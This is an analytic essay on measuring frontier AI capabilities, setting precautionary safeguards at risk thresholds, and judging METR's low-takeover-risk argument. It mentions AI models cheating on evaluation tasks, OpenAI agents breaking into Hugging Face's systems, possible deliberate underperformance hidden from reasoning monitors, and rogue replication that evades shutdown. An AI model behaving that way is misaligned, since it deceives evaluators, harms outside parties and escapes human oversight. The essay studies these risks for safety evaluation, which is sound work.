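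A strong prior can also lead people to discount a real improvement. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.8 hours. One online commenter thought readers were making too much of this and, after comparing the model's progress on other benchmarks, put the horizon at about 3.2 to 3.5 hours. METR's retest on its larger suite didn't support the lower estimate. The retest result was about 5.3 hours, and Metavert gives the later corrected figure as about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4. The commenter's figure is still inside that interval, and because the two suites share most of their tasks, the same luck could have helped the model twice.

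### Scores from the developer

OpenAI's scores are specific to Sol, so they can reveal a leap in capability that the trend can't. But they aren't an independent check, because OpenAI chose which scores to share and had an interest in the conclusion. The cheating that spoiled METR's measurement might also have affected OpenAI's other tests.

Selective publication and undetected cheating both tend to inflate scores. If a model's scores don't put it far ahead of its rivals despite this bias, that is fairly good evidence that it isn't far ahead. The evidence is weaker if the developer knows that high scores would trigger burdensome safeguards, because the developer then has a reason to test less thoroughly or leave out its best results.

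Agreement between people who read the same scores adds little evidence. *GPT-5.6*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded from OpenAI's system card that Sol was a substantial improvement on GPT-5.5 but still short of Claude Mythos. His view resembles METR's, but if OpenAI's numbers were wrong, both would be wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Precision weighting assumes that the errors in different sources are unrelated. If two estimates have the same standard deviation s, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

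s²(1 + ρ)/2.

Suppose the trend and a capability index both put a model's time horizon at 25 hours, each with a standard deviation of one doubling. An analyst who treats their errors as independent gets a 0.2% chance that the true horizon exceeds 100 hours. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.8, the chance is 1.8%. Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because ten estimates whose errors all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

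Converting the Epoch index into time horizons relies on METR's data, so the result doesn't independently confirm METR's trend. Analysts derived the rule of five index points per doubling by comparing the index with METR's horizons. Under that rule, the index's rise in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra implies that horizons doubled about every four months, close to the trend in METR's own data. An error that made every recent horizon too long would affect both the trend and the conversion.

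Analysts can also count the same evidence twice over time. If they add the combined estimate of 15 hours to the chart as Sol's result, 37% of the weight in the new point comes from the old trend. The next trend line will then fit better than it should, and will seem to justify an even narrower prior for the next model. For Sol, the next fit should use only the raw measurement, with its full interval.

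### Why a large leap would probably have been visible

Other benchmarks support METR's conclusion better than the trend does, because a general leap in ability should appear on many of them at once. Going from 25 to 200 hours is three doublings, or about 15 points on the Epoch index, which is roughly a year's progress. A model a year ahead of its competitors should have ranked first on almost every benchmark.

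Sol did not lead every benchmark. On 9 July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gave it 59 points on a broad index, one point below Claude Fable 5, although it led a separate index of coding agents. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranks Sol first of 55 models on chess puzzles, second of 38 on the hardest FrontierMath problems and seventh of 69 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. These results make a large general leap in capability very unlikely.

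They are weaker evidence against a leap confined to long, independent work. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reported a score of 53.6 for Sol, 13.1 points above Fable 5. That is a large lead on one of the more relevant benchmarks, although the figure is the developer's own. Near-equality with Fable 5 shows that Sol was not far ahead of its best rival, but both models could have been above the trend. METR's chart had no time horizon for Fable 5 that could rule this out.

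Later evidence supports METR's judgement. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, which was released more than two months after METR's report on Sol. If that figure is right, Sol's horizon was probably below 40 hours, which fits the estimates of 15 and 29 hours much better than the reading above 270 hours. Faisal also reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, and projecting back from Astra at that rate gives Sol a horizon of about 26 hours. This is weaker support because it assumes that Sol was on the trend.

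### Which evidence would be independent

Two results are independent if their errors come from different sources, and publication by different organisations doesn't guarantee that. For Sol, the most useful addition would have been new long tasks that METR wrote and ran itself, with people checking each solution for cheating. OpenAI's choice of benchmarks and the faults of the old suite would not have affected the result, and it would not have depended on earlier models having followed a trend.

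METR (2026) did something close to this in September, when it tested a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, on five tasks. These included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. Anthropic gave METR ten working days of access. Five tasks can't give a precise estimate, but their errors are largely independent of those in a trend line, so even a rough result would deserve weight as separate evidence.

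Outside tests on existing benchmarks are the next best evidence. The developer doesn't control how the test is run, but the benchmark's weaknesses remain. Artificial Analysis's result for Sol is partly independent, because the firm had also helped OpenAI with evaluation before the release.

Records of real work have different weaknesses from benchmarks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Staff needed these tasks done, so they weren't artificially tidy like those in a test suite. But the figures come from the developer, and they describe the agents in use each month, so they can't give Sol's horizon directly.

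Information about how a developer built and tested a model can also show whether a measurement is misleading. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August, the answers increased METR's confidence in the measured capabilities. An evaluator should use such answers to decide how wide to make the measurement's error range, rather than count them as another measurement.

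Weighting the evidence is difficult even with far more access. In the German version of its November report on Anthropic, published in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the evidence into one picture. Much of the evidence had come from a single company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports criticism that METR depends on that company's cooperation. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outside readers from redoing the weighting.

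## Choosing safeguards when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Even after combining all the evidence, a developer may not know whether its model has reached a capability threshold. The developer still has to choose safeguards, and the right choice depends on both the capability estimate and how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of stronger safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent if the model is over it. Without the safeguards, the expected loss is pL. With them, the developer and its users pay C. The safeguards are therefore worthwhile when

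p > C/L.

If the loss from leaving out needed safeguards (L) is 50 times the cost of applying them (C), the break-even probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 2%. (Counting C only when the safeguards turn out to be unnecessary gives C/(C + L), or 1.96%, which is practically the same.) L is smaller than the damage a successful attack would do, because the attack might never happen and the safeguards might not stop it. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the expected harm, L halves and the break-even probability rises to 4%.

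An estimate can justify safeguards without justifying a claim that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours. In the earlier calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, giving equal weight to two ways of counting its cheating produced a 16% chance that its horizon exceeded 40 hours. That is eight times the 2% line, so the safeguards would be worthwhile. But the odds are more than five to one that Sol is below the threshold, so nobody could honestly announce that it had crossed. If such an announcement requires 95% confidence, "we cannot rule it out" is accurate for any probability between 2% and 95%, so outsiders can learn very little from the phrase alone about how dangerous the model is.

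Developers don't publish their cost ratios, and L could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the loss is between 10 and 1,000 times the cost, the break-even probability is between 10% and 0.1%. The safeguards are worthwhile throughout that range at a probability of 16%, but at 1%, the figure for Sol if we trust only METR's usual scoring rule, the decision depends on the ratio. Debating L then becomes more useful than refining the probability estimate.

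Each safeguard also becomes worthwhile at a different probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that, if it has, monitoring would prevent a loss of 50 units, and limiting access to vetted users would prevent a further loss of 40. If monitoring costs 1 unit and limiting access costs another 10, monitoring is worthwhile above 2% and limiting access above 25%. At 16%, the developer should therefore monitor all users and leave access open.

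### How far below the threshold to set a warning

New safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits until a model might be over the threshold may have to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release. It can avoid this with a warning level, W, below the threshold, T, like Google DeepMind's alert threshold. Besides growth before the developer can next act, the safety margin between them has to cover later gains from better elicitation and errors in the estimate. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, it is

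log₂(T/W) = g/D + e + z√(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²).

Here g is the number of days until the developer could test again and have new safeguards working, D is the doubling time, and e is the average gain from better elicitation. The three standard deviations describe the uncertainty in the measurement, growth and elicitation. The cost ratio determines z. For a 2% line, z is 2.05, because a bell curve has 2% of its area more than 2.05 standard deviations above the mean.

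In this example, the threshold is 40 hours, and the wait and the doubling time are both 131 days, so growth uses up one doubling. We assume better elicitation adds half a doubling on average. The standard deviations are 0.5 for measurement, which is about what METR's January 2026 intervals imply, and 0.3 each for growth and elicitation. The margin is then about 2.85 doublings, a factor of 7.2, so the warning level is 5.6 hours. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

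| Assumption | Warning level |
|---|---|
| As above | 5.6 h |
| Progress twice as fast | 2.8 h |
| Half the wait | 7.9 h |
| Half the measurement error | 7.0 h |
| Loss only 10 times the cost | 7.9 h |

If a developer added a separate worst case for each error instead of combining the errors under one square root, it would set the warning at 3 hours, even though the three worst cases are unlikely to occur together.

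A warning level of 5.6 hours would have been triggered in December 2025 by GPT-5.2, whose horizon METR put at 5.9 hours. GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model with a reported horizon of about a working week, came out nearly nine months later. In this example, the margin would have made the safeguards ready between four and five months early.

Most real thresholds are described in words, so there is no natural unit for measuring how close a model is to one. OpenAI therefore chooses "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. For TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, it uses 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with doctorates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 40% when its refusals were counted as correct answers. Counting them this way builds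 in a margin for elicitation, because someone may later get around the refusals.

The margin also has to allow for delays in noticing faster progress. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic admitted it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately. A warning level for that threshold needs an especially wide margin because, as the earlier examples of bent trend lines showed, a change in the rate of progress becomes visible only after months of data.

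### Four precautionary decisions

Anthropic made the first of these decisions for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need only the baseline ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to release its next most advanced model with ASL-3 safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they were necessary and expected to improve them with use.

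Opus 4 clearly outperformed 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that Opus 4 was risky, only that it was too close to rule out. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous biological help, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. It continued testing and kept the option of returning to ASL-2. Opus 4.1 kept the same safeguards, but this did not show whether the original suspicion was correct.

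In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a web browser and other tools on its own, as High in biology and chemistry. A model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and described its decision as precautionary. In November it was still treating new models as High, and the test results were still mixed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, just below the experts' 80%. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

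OpenAI judged in the same document that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but that its models would do so in the near future. Its three kinds of test covered hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. None included an actively defended target, and OpenAI considered excellent results on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The tests could therefore show that a model was below the threshold but not that it was above it.

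Less than three months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It later assessed a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. This suggests the precaution was at most a few months early, though it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was over the threshold.

The fourth decision concerned a more serious level, Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had only preliminary test results and expert assessments from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security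 requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

The first new result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of Astra's ability, and Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

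The later evidence was much stronger because it came from new tests that measured nearly the same capability the threshold describes. Applying the threshold still took some judgement, since a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI had already been applying its strictest security to Astra because the model might be Critical, so the designation changed less than it might seem to.

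We can't tell from these cases how often precaution turns out to be necessary. Only the Astra suspicion led to a confirmed result. In the other three cases, a newer model arrived before the developer had published an answer. We also don't see the models that a developer cleared too easily.

### Who has to prove what

When results are unclear, a policy's wording can decide whether stronger safeguards are required. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4, Anthropic had to use stronger safeguards if it had not yet shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so an inconclusive result was enough to require them. By contrast, according to METR's comparison of twelve developers, Amazon applies safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so an inconclusive test does not require it to act. Meta's rule for its most serious level similarly applies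 only once someone has assessed that the model has reached that level.

xAI relies more on numerical limits, which makes it clearer whether a model has crossed the line. The doubt then shifts to whether the benchmark measures the danger.

OpenAI leaves more to judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can decide whether a model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies. If the scores are below the indicative thresholds, the group may clear the model. If a model is likely to cross the threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards before any formal decision. The framework does not state how confident the group must be, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, argues that this makes it a weak commitment. OpenAI acted cautiously in the cases above, but it could equally have read the framework as allowing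 it to wait for more evidence.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter rule for its monitoring, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. A wrong decision here does far less harm than misclassifying a whole model, so a low bar for pausing makes sense.

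Anthropic moved away from its earlier approach in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which relies on Risk Reports in which the company argues for its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. An unclear test result no longer triggers particular safeguards automatically, but Anthropic has to address it in its argument. Outside review may partly compensate for the loss of that automatic trigger. Since April, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, to request such a review. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but that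 the benefit depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies respond.

Regulation requires some caution. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their thresholds and explain how they assess them, but lets developers choose the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. It also calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

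On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a tougher standard for the whole industry that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that developers would first have to show that they can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. Under the proposal, inconclusive capability tests would matter less and tests of the safeguards would matter more, because the safeguards would have to exist whichever side of the threshold a model was on.

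### Objections to precaution

Precautionary safeguards can greatly hinder people who pose no danger. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a task sent through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Some of the people affected are defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do.

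Safeguards can also slow research. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. It also paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, though partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not proceed with workloads that did not yet meet the new requirements.

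The decision rule already includes these costs, so the line rises when they grow. If they turn out to be five times as high as expected, a line of 2% becomes 10%. Developers can also make safeguards less restrictive for legitimate users. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of its classifiers, and OpenAI gives selected defenders access to more of Astra's abilities. Better safeguards also raise L. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

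A second worry is that developers take precautions only when it is easy to do so. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 protections before it activated them for Opus 4, and its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. OpenAI had announced preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, a month before it applied that level to ChatGPT agent. Such cases are hard to interpret because good preparation makes precautions easier to take, so a well-prepared company would look the same from outside as one that acts only when precautions are easy.

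Astra is a better test because the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI accepted real delays, which counts against the objection. But under its framework, OpenAI should halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. It had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that level for Astra, it still described the update as future work.

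In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic claimed to have ruled out that the model needed it. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original system. The revised policy did describe the next weapons capability, substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, so Anthropic had something to test against. But outsiders could not tell what consequences the company would have faced if it had failed to rule that capability out, and those consequences determine how tempting it is to reach a favourable conclusion.

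Precautionary safeguards can also become permanent. Once they are in place, a developer gains little by showing that they were unnecessary, particularly if a new model is due soon. If a model will be replaced after eleven weeks, a six-week test can spare the developer at most five weeks of needless safeguards. If capabilities keep rising, it may be sensible to skip the test, because the next model will probably need the safeguards anyway.

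A developer that adopts safeguards as a precaution may stop testing and fail to notice when a model approaches the next threshold, where those safeguards are too weak. A precautionary classification should therefore have a review date, and the developer should keep testing against the level above. Anthropic's obligation to rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4 required such testing, although the standard for ruling it out was undefined.

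### When another test is worth the delay

A further test is valuable only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose using safeguards means a loss of 1 unit, going without them when the model is over the threshold means a loss of 50, and the probability that the model is over the threshold is p. Without the test, the best policy has an expected loss of 1 or 50p, whichever is smaller. With a perfect test, the developer uses safeguards only if the model is over the threshold, so the expected loss is p.

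| Chance of being over the threshold | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No safeguards | 0.25 |
| 2% | Either | 0.98 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 0.90 |
| 60% | Safeguards | 0.40 |

Testing is most valuable at the line, but never worth more than the safeguards cost. If the safeguards are ready and delaying to test would cost more than they do, the developer should apply them without further testing.

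Real tests make errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is over the threshold, and a test flags 95% of models above it and 20% of those below. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.7%, which is under the 2% line, so the developer can drop the safeguards. Allowing for both kinds of error, the test saves 0.475 units on average. If the test flags only 80% of models above the threshold, a clean result leaves a 2.7% chance. The developer would then keep the safeguards whatever the result, so the test has no value for this decision. Before delaying a release to run a test, a developer should therefore check whether the best plausible result would change its decision.

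If the safeguards are ready, the developer can usually release the model with them and test it while people use it, instead of delaying the release. Anthropic did this with Opus 4. Suppose the better test takes two weeks and the model will be in use for 26. Two weeks of possibly needless safeguards add a loss of about 0.08 units, and testing during use still reduces the total loss by about 0.44 units. If each week of holding the model back adds a loss of 0.2 units, delaying the release for the same test reduces the total loss by less than 0.08 units.

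Delaying release for a better test makes more sense if the safeguards do not exist yet. Suppose holding the model back until they are ready would mean a loss of 3 units, while releasing it unprotected has an expected loss of 5. Without a test, the developer should wait and accept the loss of 3. The better test lets it release the model after a clean result, which reduces the average loss to about 1.1. The test is therefore worth a delay that loses up to 1.9 units, four times as much as when the safeguards were ready. The case for waiting is even stronger if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because it can't recall them or impose safeguards on people who already have a copy.

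## Relying on an estimate to say that risk is low

Evaluators also use capability estimates to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. METR did this in its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it used a measured time horizon to judge the risk of catastrophe.

The catastrophe in question was an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower humanity or drive it extinct. METR examined two developments that would make one more plausible. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a very rapid rise in capability. In the second, called rogue replication, an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run without humans, keeps them and avoids being shut down. METR's argument comes to this:

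1. If the trend holds, the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's best models will stay below 20 hours for the next six months.
2. AI agents do worse in real work than on benchmark tasks, so the horizon is a rough upper limit on their practical ability.
3. A tenfold speed-up and rogue replication both require more ability than that.
4. Without either of them, the risk of a takeover is low.

The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose a researcher gives every task to an agent, spends a share c of the original working time checking the result, and has to redo the task when the agent fails, which happens with probability q. The speed-up is then

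1/(c + q).

METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. That alone keeps the speed-up below tenfold. METR also expected agents to keep failing more than 20% of day-long benchmark tasks unless they became much more reliable. If review takes 10% of the writing time and agents fail 20% of tasks, the speed-up is 3.3-fold. It would be higher if agents noticed their own failures and tried again, but any work that agents can't help with would lower it.

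METR gave no such calculation for rogue replication. It argued that an AI system hiding from the police and fraud-prevention teams would have to carry out complex operations very reliably, and that agents were far from doing so.

METR did not say what time horizon would make either development possible. Twenty hours was the top of its projection, and METR considered that still too low to be dangerous, so a reader can't tell how far above twenty hours the danger would begin. The margin below twenty hours was also limited. When METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the model's measured horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considered that far from concerning, which was fair for the model itself. But if the projected limit of 13 hours 25 minutes had risen in proportion, it would have reached 26 hours. Removing only the faulty tasks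 would have raised it to about 17 hours.

### What OpenAI told METR

METR also relied on answers from OpenAI to a list of questions. The main assurances were these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning of its models was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
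- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.
- OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound.

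METR did not independently verify any of these statements and assumed they were true. Some of its own tests would be weak evidence without them. For example, METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning and found none, but it would also have found none if OpenAI had trained the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning.

If each of the nine statements on the list had a 97% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all nine were true would be 76%. A false statement would not necessarily overturn the conclusion, but METR couldn't have detected most such errors from outside. OpenAI warned METR on 12 November that a bug might have affected the version under test, which suggests that it was cooperating in good faith. METR collected its main results after that warning.

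The statements also described OpenAI's practices in November, while the conclusion covered the following six months. OpenAI could have begun using the model for security work the next week without changing the model.

The whole argument depends on the absence of a trend break, meaning a sudden departure from past growth, and METR said it could not rule one out. That condition may leave out most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the trend holds and 10% if it breaks, and the chance of a break is 5%. The total risk is then about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the case where the trend breaks. People who quote the conclusion may easily shorten "very low if the trend holds" to "very low", which is a different claim.

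### Benchmarks and real work

METR had two kinds of evidence that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In METR's study of experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, AI tools improved productivity little or not at all, although models already had time horizons of about an hour.

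Much better data appeared in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Google published success rates for agents on tasks inside their own companies. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these rates to calculate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He then used METR's chart to estimate the same task length for current models, applying the rule that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of that length. The chart-based estimates were roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the figure from its own data, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the figure from its data.

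Part of that gap may arise because the figures measure different people's working time. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures reflect the speed of their own researchers, and those researchers are ten times faster, the real shortfall would be only three to four times.

The 80% level is also very sensitive to requests that nobody could complete. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, this halves the measured horizon. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this but requires a guess about how many requests were faulty.

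The gap looks smaller at the 50% level, which METR used in its argument. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours in October. A curve through that point and Naam's 16 minutes gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with the 33 hours that Epoch's index implies for GPT-6 Astra. The gap is about 15 times, but this estimate is rough because Naam adjusted only one of the two points on the curve.

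Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which suggests faster growth. If the slope is 1, that rise corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. The results may differ because agents improved mostly on long tasks, or because staff gave them harder short tasks as the agents improved.

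Naam presents all this as a criticism of METR's chart, though he credits METR with recognising the gap between benchmarks and real work and with developing better tests. METR had itself assumed this gap, so his data strengthen the second premise of its low-risk argument.

They don't show that AI has little effect on research. In the formula above, an agent that fails 65% of half-day tasks still makes a researcher a third faster if checking takes 10% of the time. METR's evidence on productivity is also dated. By October 2026, METR believed that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI use. Staff there said that AI mainly assisted researchers rather than working alone.

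### Beyond 20 hours

The first premise was already in doubt before the six months had passed. In its Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours, and judged that the companies' internal models probably had horizons of at least 16 hours, according to Metavert. Those figures cover several developers, so they don't refute a projection for OpenAI alone. But once GPT-6 Astra had a reported horizon of about a working week, nobody could have renewed the argument with the same bound.

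Once a model passes 20 hours, this argument no longer gives a reason to think the risk is low. That doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because METR never claimed that models become dangerous at 20 hours. An evaluator could defend a higher bound, but would need to explain why, say, 80 hours is still too little for a tenfold speed-up.

Or the evaluator could rely more heavily on the gap between benchmarks and real work. But a constant gap only delays when AI reaches a given level of capability in real work. Even the 33-fold gap that Naam calculated amounts to five doublings, a delay of about 22 months if horizons double every 131 days and 15 months if they double every 89.

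A more capable model can undermine both the bound and one of the reasons for trusting the test. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to sabotage its tests in a sophisticated way, partly because it was too unreliable to do so, with an 80% horizon probably below two hours. Metavert reports that a few months later, METR put the companies' internal models at three to four hours on the same measure.

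METR has since asked different questions. Its Frontier Risk Report also covered the companies' monitoring and security, and in the autumn METR directly examined the acceleration of research at Anthropic.

Direct evidence can be weak as well. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field, and relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports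 that the model had automated any key field, neither of which was available when Anthropic released the model.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model can meet it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can also meet it through its overall pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that pace to double, so that one year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than causes such as more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

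In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In September, as thezvi notes, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which could be below or above two.

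METR published its findings on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the August report covered. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In a separate assessment for October, METR estimated the pace at about twice the earlier rate and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of that assessment, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

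The statistics can't settle whether growth has more than doubled. METR's interval for the growth of Anthropic's capability index is 1.5 to 2.8 times. If we treat that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that growth has more than doubled is about 37% when the curve is centred on METR's estimate of 1.9, and about 56% when it is centred on the middle of the interval. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

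On a strict reading of Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace of progress compared with 2024 and early 2025 may fall short of the threshold. The policy compares the current pace with what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Suppose the pace has doubled and, as METR guesses, AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 1.2 times the old rate, so the current pace is only 1.67 times what Anthropic would expect without AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced its speed-up in 2025, which raises the baseline further. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

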